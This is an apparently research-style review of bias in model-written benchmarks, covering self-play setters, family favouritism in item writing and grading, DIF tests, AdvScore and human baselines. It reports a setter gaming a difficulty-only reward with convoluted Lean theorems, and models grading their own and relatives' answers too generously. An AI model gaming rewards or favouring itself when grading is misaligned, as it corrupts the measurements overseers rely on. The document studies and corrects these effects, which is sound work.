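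Setters in the duels also responded to the incentive to write difficult puzzles. Both players can see the earlier rounds, and opponents solved 594 of 918 puzzles in the first round but 490 of 918 in the last. The weakest of the three extra models had its solve rate fall by about 0.8 percentage points per round, more than twice as much as the strongest. So the later puzzles widened the gap between stronger and weaker models on average, even though setters earned points only for difficulty.

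The incentive shapes a setter's behavior much more in training than in 14 rounds of play. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives the usual reward for a setter in such training as 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of a solver's attempts that succeed, as long as at least one attempt succeeds and at least one fails. This excludes impossible problems but otherwise rewards only difficulty.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of continuing this kind of training for a long time. The setter wrote theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof, and the solver tried to prove them. With a reward based only on the solver's success rate, the setter gradually turned to long, convoluted theorems. More than 80% of them ended in a conclusion of the form "this or that", and they didn't help the solver with the problems the researchers wanted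 it to solve. The solver's proofs were all correct, so the fault was in how the reward was defined.

Bailey and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the difficulty reward by a quality score. A third model, the guide, gave high scores to theorems that were relevant to an unsolved problem and had a simple conclusion without unnecessary assumptions. The share of theorems with "or" conclusions then stayed close to the share in the original problems. The guide started from the same base model as the setter and the solver, so it could have shared their blind spots. To write its instructions, the researchers ran a long trial, read the theorems it produced, and told the guide to give lower scores to theorems with the faults they found.

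## Whether items favour or penalise the setter's own family

A question can be hard for most models but easy for those in the setter's own family. Models in a family have similar training data and often the same base model, so they may share the setter's knowledge, habits and mistakes. A test written by one company's model could therefore rank that company's other models too high, or too low if the setter picked questions that exploit a weakness the whole family shares.

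### Why relatives might do better or worse

A setter tends to write about topics it handles well, in phrasing that is also familiar to its relatives. Shared errors help those relatives more directly. If the setter mistakenly records 3:50 as the answer to the train puzzle, a relative that makes the same mistake gets the mark.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *SILENCER*. If model *i* gives answer *y* to a question with probability *p*ᵢ(*y*), and its first answer becomes the key, its second answer matches with probability Σ *p*ᵢ(*y*)². If another model *j* supplies the key, the probability is Σ *p*ᵢ(*y*)*p*ⱼ(*y*). Suppose one model answers 1:50 in 80% of attempts and 2:50 in the rest, and another answers 1:50 in 30% and 2:50 in the rest. Whichever answer is right, they match their own keys 68% and 58% of the time, but each other's only 38% of the time. The proof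 covers only the average over models, so a single model can match another's key more often than its own. For example, a model that splits 60 to 40 between two answers matches its own key 52% of the time, but 60% of the time it matches the key of a model that always gives the first answer.

Selecting items that models fail has the opposite effect. Models did unusually badly on language tests filtered with their own base model, and *M-GATE* (2026) found something similar for whole families. This grammar test uses items that fooled a panel of models from five families. The researchers rescored each family's models on only the items that had fooled at least two of the other four panel members, so that the family had no part in selecting them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Meta's models gained 0.12, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each. The gains remained when the researchers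 excluded each family's panel member.

### Favouring relatives when grading

A model can also favour its family by grading answers generously, even on questions that people wrote. To measure this, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and rate one another's answers, and collected human ratings of the same answers. They then fitted a regression of roughly this form:

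model's rating = leniency + β × human rating + γ (if it wrote the answer) + λ (if a relative did).

The human rating stands in for quality, so γ and λ measure how much extra credit a model gives itself and its relatives for equally good work. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. GPT and Claude models also overrated their relatives' answers, but Llama and Mistral models didn't. The effects were small, but about as large as the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

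If one model both writes the questions and grades the answers, an advantage for its own family could come from either role. Grading with software removes this ambiguity, but models in the family can still gain an advantage by making the same mistakes as the setter and matching wrong answers in its key.

### Comparing models of equal ability

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if models of equal ability from two groups have different chances of solving it. The Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard check for DIF, sorts models by ability and compares the groups within each level. Suppose 20 models from the setter's family and 20 other models try the train puzzle, and we sort them by scores on anchor items.

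| Anchor score | Relatives right | Relatives wrong | Others right | Others wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| High | 4 | 1 | 9 | 6 |

Ten models in each group solve the puzzle, so the raw success rates are equal. But most of the relatives are weak models. Among weak models, 40% of the relatives and 20% of the others succeed. Among strong models, the rates are 80% and 60%.

To combine the two levels, the test multiplies relatives right by others wrong, divides by the number of models at that level, and adds up the results. It does the same with relatives wrong and others right, then divides the first sum by the second:

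(6×4/20 + 4×6/20) / (9×1/20 + 1×9/20) = 2.4 / 0.9 ≈ 2.7.

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no differential item functioning (DIF). Here, the odds of success for a model from the setter's family are about 2.7 times those for an equally able model from outside it. But with only 40 models, a ratio this far from 1 would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. We would need about 120 models in the same proportions to reach the usual 5% threshold for one item.

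Few families have that many models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which looked for DIF in a safety test, compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic because no other named developer had enough. When families are too small, researchers can pool all of a setter's items in a logistic regression that predicts each answer from the model's anchor ability, the item's difficulty and whether the model belongs to the setter's family.

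As before, ability scores have to come from anchor items. If a setter's relatives had an advantage on every item of its test, their total scores would rise too, so matching models on those totals would hide the advantage.

Differential item functioning (DIF) can be very common. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated items with their English versions, using an anchor-based correction. On average, 48% of items per language showed significant DIF on MGSM, a set of school maths problems, and 32% did on MMLU.

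### Why raw accuracy misleads

Many studies use simpler comparisons. Zheng and colleagues took each family's accuracy on items its own models wrote and subtracted its accuracy on everyone else's. This accounts for the family's ability but not for item difficulty. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) compared models from the setter's family with other models on the same items, which keeps difficulty constant but leaves differences in ability. It found differences close to zero for four families, but a weak family with an unfair advantage could produce the same result.

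An invented example with two families shows what goes wrong.

| | Items by family A | Items by family B |
|---|---|---|
| Models from family A | 70% | 85% |
| Models from family B | 50% | 75% |

Family A does 10 points better on its own items than their difficulty would predict, although its raw scores suggest that they penalise it. A scores 15 points lower on them than on family B's items, but B scores 25 points lower on them than on its own. A also outscores B by 20 points on A's items, but half of that lead is ability, since A leads by 10 points on B's items too. Correcting for either difficulty or ability leaves 10 points, which statisticians call the interaction between setter and answerer.

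With more than two families, we can isolate the interaction between setter and answerer by subtracting the matching answerer's and setter's averages from each cell of the table, then adding back the overall average. With only two families, A and B, we can't tell whether A's items favour A or B's items favour B, because either would produce the same numbers.

*TraceDance* (2026) makes the correction item by item, subtracting the other eight models' average pass rate on an item from each model's result. It then compares the differences across items from different source families. *MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about people's motives, makes its comparison within the benchmark. Models related to its question writers scored 5.88 points higher overall, but their lead on the model-written tasks was no larger than expected, so they seem to have scored higher because they were better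 models, not because the questions favoured them.

### Correcting BenchBench's family gaps

Zheng and colleagues published family gaps for their English computer-science items, but they warn that a gap may only mean that a family wrote harder items. We can estimate a correction for difficulty from their table of setters, which gives the panel's average success rate on each setter's items. Removing a family's own answers from those averages shows how much better or worse the other families did on the same items.

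| Family | Own items minus others' items | Same gap for other families | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.5 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.9 | −1.1 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.4 | −1.4 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −2.4 | −6.7 |

All figures are in percentage points, rounded after subtraction. The last column is approximate because the setter averages cover only items that software could grade, while the family accuracies appear to include answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro graded.

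Correcting for item difficulty removes Qwen's apparent penalty, because its items were hard for every model. It also turns the small advantages of Gemini and Llama into small disadvantages, because their items were easy for every model. Apart from Claude's, all the corrected gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

Claude's gap shrinks by only about a quarter. The estimate comes from 243 answers and has a standard error of about 2.7 points. If there were no family effects, at least one of eight families would still show a gap this large about 10% of the time, so the evidence for a real penalty is suggestive but not strong.

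The "family" here was also a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering its own questions. It matched its own answer key on 79% of them, while the other models averaged about 86%. Claude may have written about its own weaknesses, or it may have written more items in a format that it handles badly whoever the setter is. The difference in averages can't rule out the second explanation. Comparing the setters' items within each format would help.

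*SemVerBench* (2026), a test of the rules for choosing compatible software versions, also found that one family, Gemini, scored significantly lower on the items it had proposed than on those from other models. The largest advantage on a family's own items was 10 points, for GPT-4.1, but with only 60 such items, that could be chance (*p* of about 0.10). These gaps are also not adjusted for item difficulty, so Gemini's items may have been harder.

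### How wrong keys help their writer

Yuan and colleagues report a much clearer advantage. They had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write tests of mathematics and language understanding. To compare tests of different difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group. A model's self-bias is this ratio on its own test minus its ratio on a human-written test (MATH for mathematics, MMLU-Pro for language).

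The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference group averages 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 equals about six percentage points.

Some models may have seen the human-written test's questions in training, which would make their ratios on it too high and their self-bias too low. Yuan and colleagues found statistical signs of this for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding.

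We can avoid the problem by comparing each model's results on its own test with its results on the other models' tests. The same seven models served as the reference group, so their ratios average 1 on every test, and an advantage for one lowers the average of the rest. In mathematics, an average self-bias of 0.103 therefore implies an average of −0.017 on other models' tests, a gap of 0.120. The same calculation gives a gap of 0.067 in language understanding. The human-written test cancels out of these figures, so contamination can't explain the advantage.

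Yuan and colleagues then looked for its sources by changing one part of the test at a time.

| What came from the model itself | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Only the choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the answer key to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

In the second row, OpenAI's o3-mini reworded the questions and wrote the keys in place of people. The three effects add up to more than the total, so they overlap, but the key clearly matters most. According to o3-mini, about 12% of the models' mathematics keys were wrong. A model that always repeated its own mistakes would gain 12 points over models that never made those mistakes, so wrong keys could account for most of the effect.

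### Fixing the items or mixing the setters

The researchers tried to reduce each source of bias. Each setter merged its topic list with the others', a randomly chosen setter reworded each question, and the original setter reconsidered its answer key after seeing every setter's answer. The researchers then mixed items from several setters into one test, first weighting the setters equally, then giving more weight to those whose results agreed with the mixture's. They also added a third task, commonsense reasoning, with HellaSwag as the human-written test.

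| Average self-bias | Mathematics | Language | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| After the three changes to items | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| After also mixing setters equally | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| After weighting the setters | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The final tests also agreed better with the human-written ones. The correlation between models' scores rose from 0.79 to 0.94 in mathematics, from 0.68 to 0.83 in language understanding and from 0.65 to 0.81 in commonsense reasoning. With a second method of writing tests included, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009.

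Most of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing items from different setters, which doesn't make any single item fairer. In a test from seven setters, each model wrote only a seventh of the items, so its advantage shrinks in proportion. Average self-bias was 0.031 for mixtures of three setters and 0.008 for mixtures of seven, roughly what dilution alone would produce. The changes to the items removed only 17% of the bias in mathematics, 36% in language understanding and 15% in commonsense reasoning.

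Reconsidering the answer keys helped less than their importance would suggest, probably because few of them improved. The share of correct mathematics keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. A key from a reliable outside source, such as a program that computes the answer, should help more.

### When one model writes, answers and grades

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied translation, which has no single correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts, translated them and graded the translations. The main experiments covered translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, with 200 texts in each language.

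Their measure of self-bias is a model's average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks. First place is rank 1, so a negative number means the model favours itself. To separate bias in writing the texts from bias in grading the translations, they also used an independent neural metric to score translations of the models' texts, and had the models grade translations of human-written texts.

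| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Graded the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Did both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When the models did both the writing and the grading, each ranked itself first. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but only Claude's results suggest that writing adds much to the bias from grading. All three models showed more bias when they did both than when they only wrote, but Gemini and GPT showed no more than when they only graded. The comparison with grading alone is rough because that experiment used different texts.

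The measure also exaggerates how much a model's own benchmark raises its rank, because the other two models' benchmarks favour their own writers too. If each benchmark raises its writer by 0.2 places and lowers the other two models by 0.1, every model's measured bias is −0.3 rather than −0.2.

The researchers traced part of the writing bias to repetitive texts. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts were more like each other than like the other models' texts, even on different topics. Some of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrase dozens of times, and Gemini was somewhat better than the other two models at cleaning up this repetition when translating them. Models also wrote easier texts when they had to supply a reference translation as well, which suggests they avoided what they couldn't translate.

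When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, the bias was between −0.15 and +0.14, with no consistent direction. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues found a similar pattern when the models wrote and graded chat prompts. They describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero, which is true for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's bias was about −0.21 in both languages, almost the same as in Bemba.

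To reduce the bias, they kept only the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts. Compared with 50 random texts, this selection reduced the bias from −0.21 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.24 to −0.20 for GPT when the independent metric was the grader. Claude's went from −0.05 to +0.05. When the models also graded, the selection helped Gemini but made almost no difference to GPT or Claude, because varying the texts doesn't correct the grader's bias.

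### Why the results differ

The corrected BenchBench gaps average about zero, while Yuan and colleagues found an advantage equal to 7% to 12% of the average score. How the studies handled wrong keys probably explains much of the difference. Zheng and colleagues filtered out items whose keys another model judged wrong. They also gave every setter the same list of topics, which limits the advantage from choosing familiar ones. Average accuracy was around 88%, so the models had little room to gain.

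These explanations also fit the translation results, where the bias was largest when models graded their own work or wrote in languages they knew poorly. BenchBench mostly avoided both. The explanations don't account for Claude doing worse on its own items, which conflicts with the average result in *SILENCER*. Researchers could test whether the answer keys are responsible by restoring BenchBench's rejected items and checking whether own-family advantages appear.

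### What several setters can and cannot show

A good multi-setter design gives every setter the same topics and formats and has every model answer every item. With at least three families, it can show which families each setter's items favour. Each family should also include answerers other than the setter, so that a model's familiarity with its own questions isn't mistaken for a family effect. Answer keys and grades should come from outside the families under test. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) follows part of this advice. It divides question writing equally among Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models and has GPT and Claude models check the results before people do.

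Another precaution is to score each model only on items that its own family didn't write. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of how models use software tools, found that this changed the models' scores but not their ranking. Such scores generally need a correction for difficulty, because each family faces a different set of items. Without it, a family that wrote the hardest items would gain by skipping them.

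Mixing setters can also be unfair to newcomers. If seven families write a test, each keeps a seventh of its advantage, but a model from an eighth family has none.

Using more model setters cannot reveal a quirk that they all share. Suppose every setter writes train puzzles that assume a clock change, and models that make the same assumption gain ten points on every setter's items. The gain would be part of those models' averages, so subtracting the averages would remove it, and the corrected table would show no family effects. Adding more setters with the same quirk would only make that result look more secure.

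*SILENCER*'s weighting could make this worse because it favours setters whose results agree with the mixture's. If six setters share the assumption and the seventh doesn't, the seventh may get the least weight even though its items are the best.

Researchers need items from outside the group of setters to detect a quirk the setters share. *SemVerBench* includes items from the official test suites for version rules. Claude Opus scored 90% on items from its own family, 87% on those from other models and 98% on the official ones, so the model-written items were harder for it whichever family wrote them. The gap could come from more demanding questions or from a shared quirk. But every model made some of the same kinds of mistakes on the official items, so the setters can't have invented those weaknesses.

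## Using human answers to check adversarial items

Human answers can reveal a quirk that all model families share, which comparing models with one another can't do. When skilled people reliably give the keyed answer to an item that strong models fail, the key is probably right and the wording clear. If the key were wrong, most of the people would be marked wrong too, and if the question were ambiguous, their answers would usually be split.

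Even one or two human answers per item can help a lot. In the earlier example, the builder kept only the items that a strong target failed, which left 30 flawed items and 19 sound ones. Suppose a skilled person gives the keyed answer to 90% of the sound items and 10% of the flawed ones. If the builder then keeps only the items this person gets right, about 3 flawed and 17 sound ones remain, and the flawed share falls from 61% to 15%. A second person with the same accuracy and independent mistakes would bring it down to 2%. Human answers work best on items that people find easy. If the items were so hard that the first person solved only 30% of the sound ones, only about 6 sound items would remain alongside the 3 flawed ones.

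### How AdvScore works

Sung, Gor and colleagues turn this comparison into a number called AdvScore in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (posted in 2024, published in 2025). They first fit the two-parameter curve to the answers of people and models together. They write β for ability, θ for difficulty and γ for discrimination, where this report uses θ, *b* and *a*. In this report's notation, *p*(θ) is the chance that a test taker of ability θ answers correctly.

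They then take the people whose ability is above the average for people, and the models whose ability is above the average for models. If θ_H and θ_M are the average abilities of these two groups, an item's margin is

μ = *p*(θ_H) − *p*(θ_M).

If the skilled people have an 80% chance of success and the skilled models 30%, the margin is 0.5.

Disagreement among experts, defined as people at least one standard deviation above the human average, lowers the score. Sung and colleagues calculate the average distance, δ, between each expert's fitted chance of success and the mean of these chances, then divide the margin by 1 + δ.

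The last part is a bonus for discrimination, based on the item's information, *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), added up over all levels of ability. The slope of the curve is *a*·*p*(1 − *p*), so the information is *a* times the slope. Adding up the slope gives the total rise of the curve, which is 1:

∫ *a*²*p*(1 − *p*) dθ = *a* ∫ (d*p*/dθ) dθ = *a* · (1 − 0) = *a*.

An item's total information is therefore just its discrimination, whatever its difficulty. The bonus, κ = 1 − exp(−*a*), rescales this to lie between 0 and 1, and the full formula is

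AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

A dataset's score is the average over its items. It can't exceed 2, and a negative score means the skilled models did better than the skilled people.

### Scores for four datasets

Sung and colleagues built one of their four datasets, ADVQA, themselves. Five trivia writers produced 399 questions in an interface that showed them, as they typed, how several small models responded. An editor removed weak questions, and eight teams of three or four trivia experts played against models and flagged ill-posed ones. After this, 182 questions remained. Crowdworkers also answered them.

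TRICKME contains older trivia questions that people wrote to beat models, and FM2 contains claims to judge true or false. BAMBOOGLE asks short questions that combine two facts, such as "Who directed the highest grossing film?" It had no human answers, so the researchers collected 10,391 from 165 crowdworkers. The ten models ranged from a 2020 retrieval system to GPT-4 and Llama 3.

| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin (μ) | Expert disagreement (δ) | Discrimination bonus (κ) |
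|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TRICKME | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| BAMBOOGLE | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

We can check BAMBOOGLE's score by hand: −0.12 / 1.11 × 1.93 = −0.21. The same calculation comes within 0.01 of the other three scores, which is as close as rounded averages allow. Sung and colleagues give TRICKME a margin of 0.13 in their text, but that would produce a score of 0.20, so the margin of 0.09 in their table must be correct.

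ADVQA and BAMBOOGLE have the same discrimination bonus, equivalent to an *a* of about 2.7. Both separate stronger from weaker test takers sharply, but on BAMBOOGLE the stronger ones tend to be models. A builder who looked only at discrimination would think the two sets were equally good adversarial tests. The bonus also makes negative scores more negative. Without it, BAMBOOGLE would have scored −0.11.

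Sung and colleagues then recalculated the scores with the models available in each year from 2020 to 2024. TRICKME had the highest score in 2020 but fell sharply afterwards. BAMBOOGLE declined from 2021, and its score and FM2's have been negative since 2022. ADVQA's score fell the least.

The trend is believable, but the early scores depend on very few models, with one from 2020 and one more from each of the next two years. ADVQA also had two advantages. It was written in 2023, so models had less time to catch up, and its writers were competing for prizes of up to $500 that depended on AdvScore. The strongest model in the study was GPT-4, so the 2024 scores don't show whether ADVQA is still adversarial. Checking would be fairly easy, because the human answers can be reused.

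### What AdvScore can miss

AdvScore can't pick out the items in a dataset that people find easier than models do, a problem that doesn't show in the dataset averages. Sung and colleagues restrict *a* to positive values, so a higher ability always means a higher fitted chance of success. Every item in a fit therefore gets a positive margin if the skilled people have a higher average ability than the skilled models, and a negative margin if their average is lower.

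One BAMBOOGLE question asks for the founding date of the university where scientists discovered plutonium. About 45% of people and 17% of models got it right, yet it scored −0.365. Sung and colleagues see this as a sign that raw success rates are misleading. It seems more likely that a single ability scale doesn't fit the item. People did better on it than their overall ability predicts, which is differential item functioning between people and models. Builders of adversarial tests are looking for such items, and a better way to find them would be to test for differential item functioning directly, with people and models as the two groups and anchor items to match them.

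The discount for disagreement is also weak. Since δ can't exceed 0.5, it can remove at most a third of an item's score. It uses the experts' fitted chances of answering correctly instead of their actual answers. On an item with a flat curve, every expert has a 50% chance, so δ is zero even if their answers were split. The margin is zero too, which prevents a high score. On a steep item with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1.5, experts with abilities of 1 and 2 have chances of 18% and 82%, so the formula cuts the score by about a quarter although nothing is wrong with the item.

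An ADVQA question about the colour of the sky in Ivan Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave* shows how little the discount does. The expected answer is orange, and 67% of people but only 8% of models got it right. The sky has several colours, and Sung and colleagues themselves consider the question ambiguous, yet the discount lowered its score only from 0.21 to 0.19. People can agree on an answer because they make the same assumption as the question setter, even if the question doesn't justify it.

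When nobody answers a question correctly, its discrimination estimate comes mostly from the prior and its margin is close to zero. A sound question that is too hard for everyone therefore gets about the same score as an impossible one.

The choice of test takers also affects the results. Only ten models were tested, four of them Llama models, and the margin uses only the above-average ones. Trivia experts answered ADVQA, but only crowdworkers answered BAMBOOGLE, so "skilled" there means better than the average crowdworker. One crowdworker answered "No idea" to the question about the highest-grossing film. Some of the difference between 0.31 and −0.21 may come from the people rather than the questions. Having the same experts answer all four datasets would show how much.

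### When people see through a trick

Even a well-measured gap between people and models can come from a trick. A well-known example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to get a car washed. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. Hiding, neutralising or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, while changes to the goal had smaller and less consistent effects. The short distance seems to mislead them.

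*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,145 items built on this principle. Each is a request for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and includes numbers that suggest a calculation. Experts wrote a set of examples, models expanded it, and the researchers selected versions that a strong model failed. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time.

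In some failures, a model pointed out the problem but then did what the user asked. GLM-5.1 did this on 44% of items and avoided the trap on 27%. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked the models about the underlying fact without the misleading context. The models answered more than 90% correctly. The researchers conclude that the models have the necessary common sense but the framing suppresses it. Their conclusion is convincing for these cases, but the models had already noticed the problem in them, so the result is weak evidence about the cases where they never mentioned it.

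Whether these items measure ability depends on what the test claims to measure. Checking that a plan can work before calculating its cost is a useful skill, and the items may test it well. But failing them is poor evidence that a model doesn't know that water runs through a slotted spoon. Wu and colleagues collected no human answers, so they can't show that people would refuse these requests.

### What BrainBench can't show

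*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 trick questions in 20 categories, designed to be trivial for people. Eight Claude and GPT models scored between 39.7% and 80.3%. Tang interprets the errors as a gap in common sense between models and people, but acknowledges that the study has no formal human baseline. The results show differences between the models, but without human scores they can't show whether the models do worse than people, or by how much.

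Three of the questions were never solved by any model. Tang calls these shared blind spots, but wrong answer keys or unclear wording would produce the same result. One question in the benchmark asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired. The key is "sail", because the boat has to be at the dock. A sensible person might object that a boat that needs repair may not be safe to sail, but nobody put the question to people, so we don't know how many would object.

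The questions about negation also need checking. GPT-4o Mini, which tied for the lowest score overall, did best on them at 73%, while GPT-5.4 with extended thinking did worst at 47%. Wrong answer keys or chance can produce this kind of reversal, and the category has only five questions. Tang describes ten attempts per question, but the published totals imply three, so the two scores are 11 and 7 right answers out of 15. Having a few careful people answer those five questions would tell us more than running the models again.

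People don't always find such questions trivial. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 of the 53 models chose "walk" on a single attempt. When 10,000 people faced the same choice, 71.5% chose "drive", the correct answer. The people had two buttons and little time, so some of the errors were probably careless. But for random guessing to explain all the errors, 57% of the people would have to have guessed, so some of them probably did think that walking was the right answer.

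### Choosing and reporting a human baseline

Test conditions can change the human score a great deal. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images and found that 52 gave no human baseline. It then had people answer items from ten of these benchmarks, reduced to two options each. People scored 67% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81% when they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked. Thirteen of 20 models beat the first human score, but only six beat the second.

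People can also fail sound items, so human failure is weaker evidence against an item than human success is in its favour. On one item from V\*, a test of small details in large images, 13 of 14 models of the same general type answered correctly, but at most two of five people did in any condition. The detail may have been too small for them to see on the screen.

Items that people solve and strong models fail may also be getting rare. Of 518 items that people got right in the best condition, only two were answered incorrectly by nine or more of the 11 strong models that Kang and colleagues analysed.

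*AUDITA* (Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues, 2026), a set of 9,690 questions about sounds and music, included trivia players in its human baseline. Without answer options, people averaged 32% correct and models less than 9%. With four options, people scored 60% and models 16%. Random guessing would give 25%, so poor audio recognition alone can't explain the models' 16%. The models may have failed to give a usable answer, or the wrong options may have been unusually likely to mislead them. The baseline has only 1,517 human answers, which cover at most 16% of the questions, so most questions have no human check.

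Who should answer the items depends on the purpose. To check an answer key, researchers need people who know the subject. For claims that a model has reached human level, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to describe the participants' expertise, the resources they could use and any differences between their test and the model's. It asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why and provide another reference point.

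### When the items are too hard for most people

Even experts may solve too few research-level questions to provide a useful baseline. But checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and researchers can use this in several ways.

| Method | What it verifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checking | A formal statement follows from the accepted axioms | Whether the statement means the same as the original question |
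| Running code | An answer passes certain tests on a certain system | Whether the tests accept all correct answers and reject all wrong ones |
| Expert adjudication | Qualified people accept the question and key after examining the arguments | Whether they all missed the same mistake |

None of these methods can show that an item is hard because of the intended skill.

**Formal proofs.** In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The risk is in translating the question into Lean. For instance, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a true statement can become false without an error message. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and found 398 defects that a computer could confirm, half of them in a single benchmark. They corrected 20 unprovable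 statements on which two models had scored zero. One model then proved three of them, and the other proved two. Other translation errors make a statement easier than the original, which raises scores.

Expert review doesn't catch all of these errors in advance. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements. People with expertise in Lean and mathematics must review every statement, but contributors have still had to fix 291 faulty translations. The maintainers also have AI systems try to prove and disprove the statements, and most of the results reveal translation errors. A surprisingly easy proof is therefore a good reason to check the question for mistakes.

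Two problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős show why people still have to read the statements being proved. The AI system Aristotle proved a Lean version of problem 124, but according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, it exploited a formulation weaker than Erdős had intended. *Formal Conjectures* mentions only an unnecessary extra assumption, which the proof didn't use. Both accounts could be right, because a proof can ignore an extra assumption and still answer a question that is too easy. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Aristotle's first proof settled one reading of the problem, and people on a forum had to decide which reading was intended before AI could resolve the problem. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a project in which Lean accepted 21 supporting theorems while the main target remained unproved.

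It helps to write the formal statement before anyone has an answer. *Formal Conjectures* already contained the Jacobian conjecture when a counterexample appeared in 2026, so nobody could have adapted the statement to fit the result.

If the question is what a program prints, running the program gives the correct answer. Tests of whether a model has fixed a piece of software are less reliable, because someone has to decide what counts as fixed. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 programming tasks to produce a set of 500. OpenAI later audited 138 of these that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. As with Humanity's Last Exam, selecting the tasks a strong model failed produced a high share of flawed ones.

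OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in about 30% of the 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. A model that solved every sound task and no flawed one would score about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the flawed tasks. Perhaps some tests were too lenient, or the model guessed a requirement that the task didn't state.

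Experts can judge wording and intent, which Lean and software tests cannot. They should work out their own answer before seeing the key, then compare the competing answers without knowing which is the key or which came from a model. Otherwise a fluent but wrong argument may persuade them. This is a real risk with AI solutions. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project in which only 6.5% of 200 graded AI solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct".

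Asking more models to review an item is a poor substitute for human answers. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that several AI reviews of a mathematical argument all missed gaps that appeared when GPT-5.6-Sol translated it into Lean. The same model then repaired the gaps. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found that small models are also bad at recognising ambiguous sentences when asked directly, though current models may do better. When few people can solve an item, it is sensible to have a computer check whatever it can and save the experts' time for deciding whether the formal statement or the software test matches the question.
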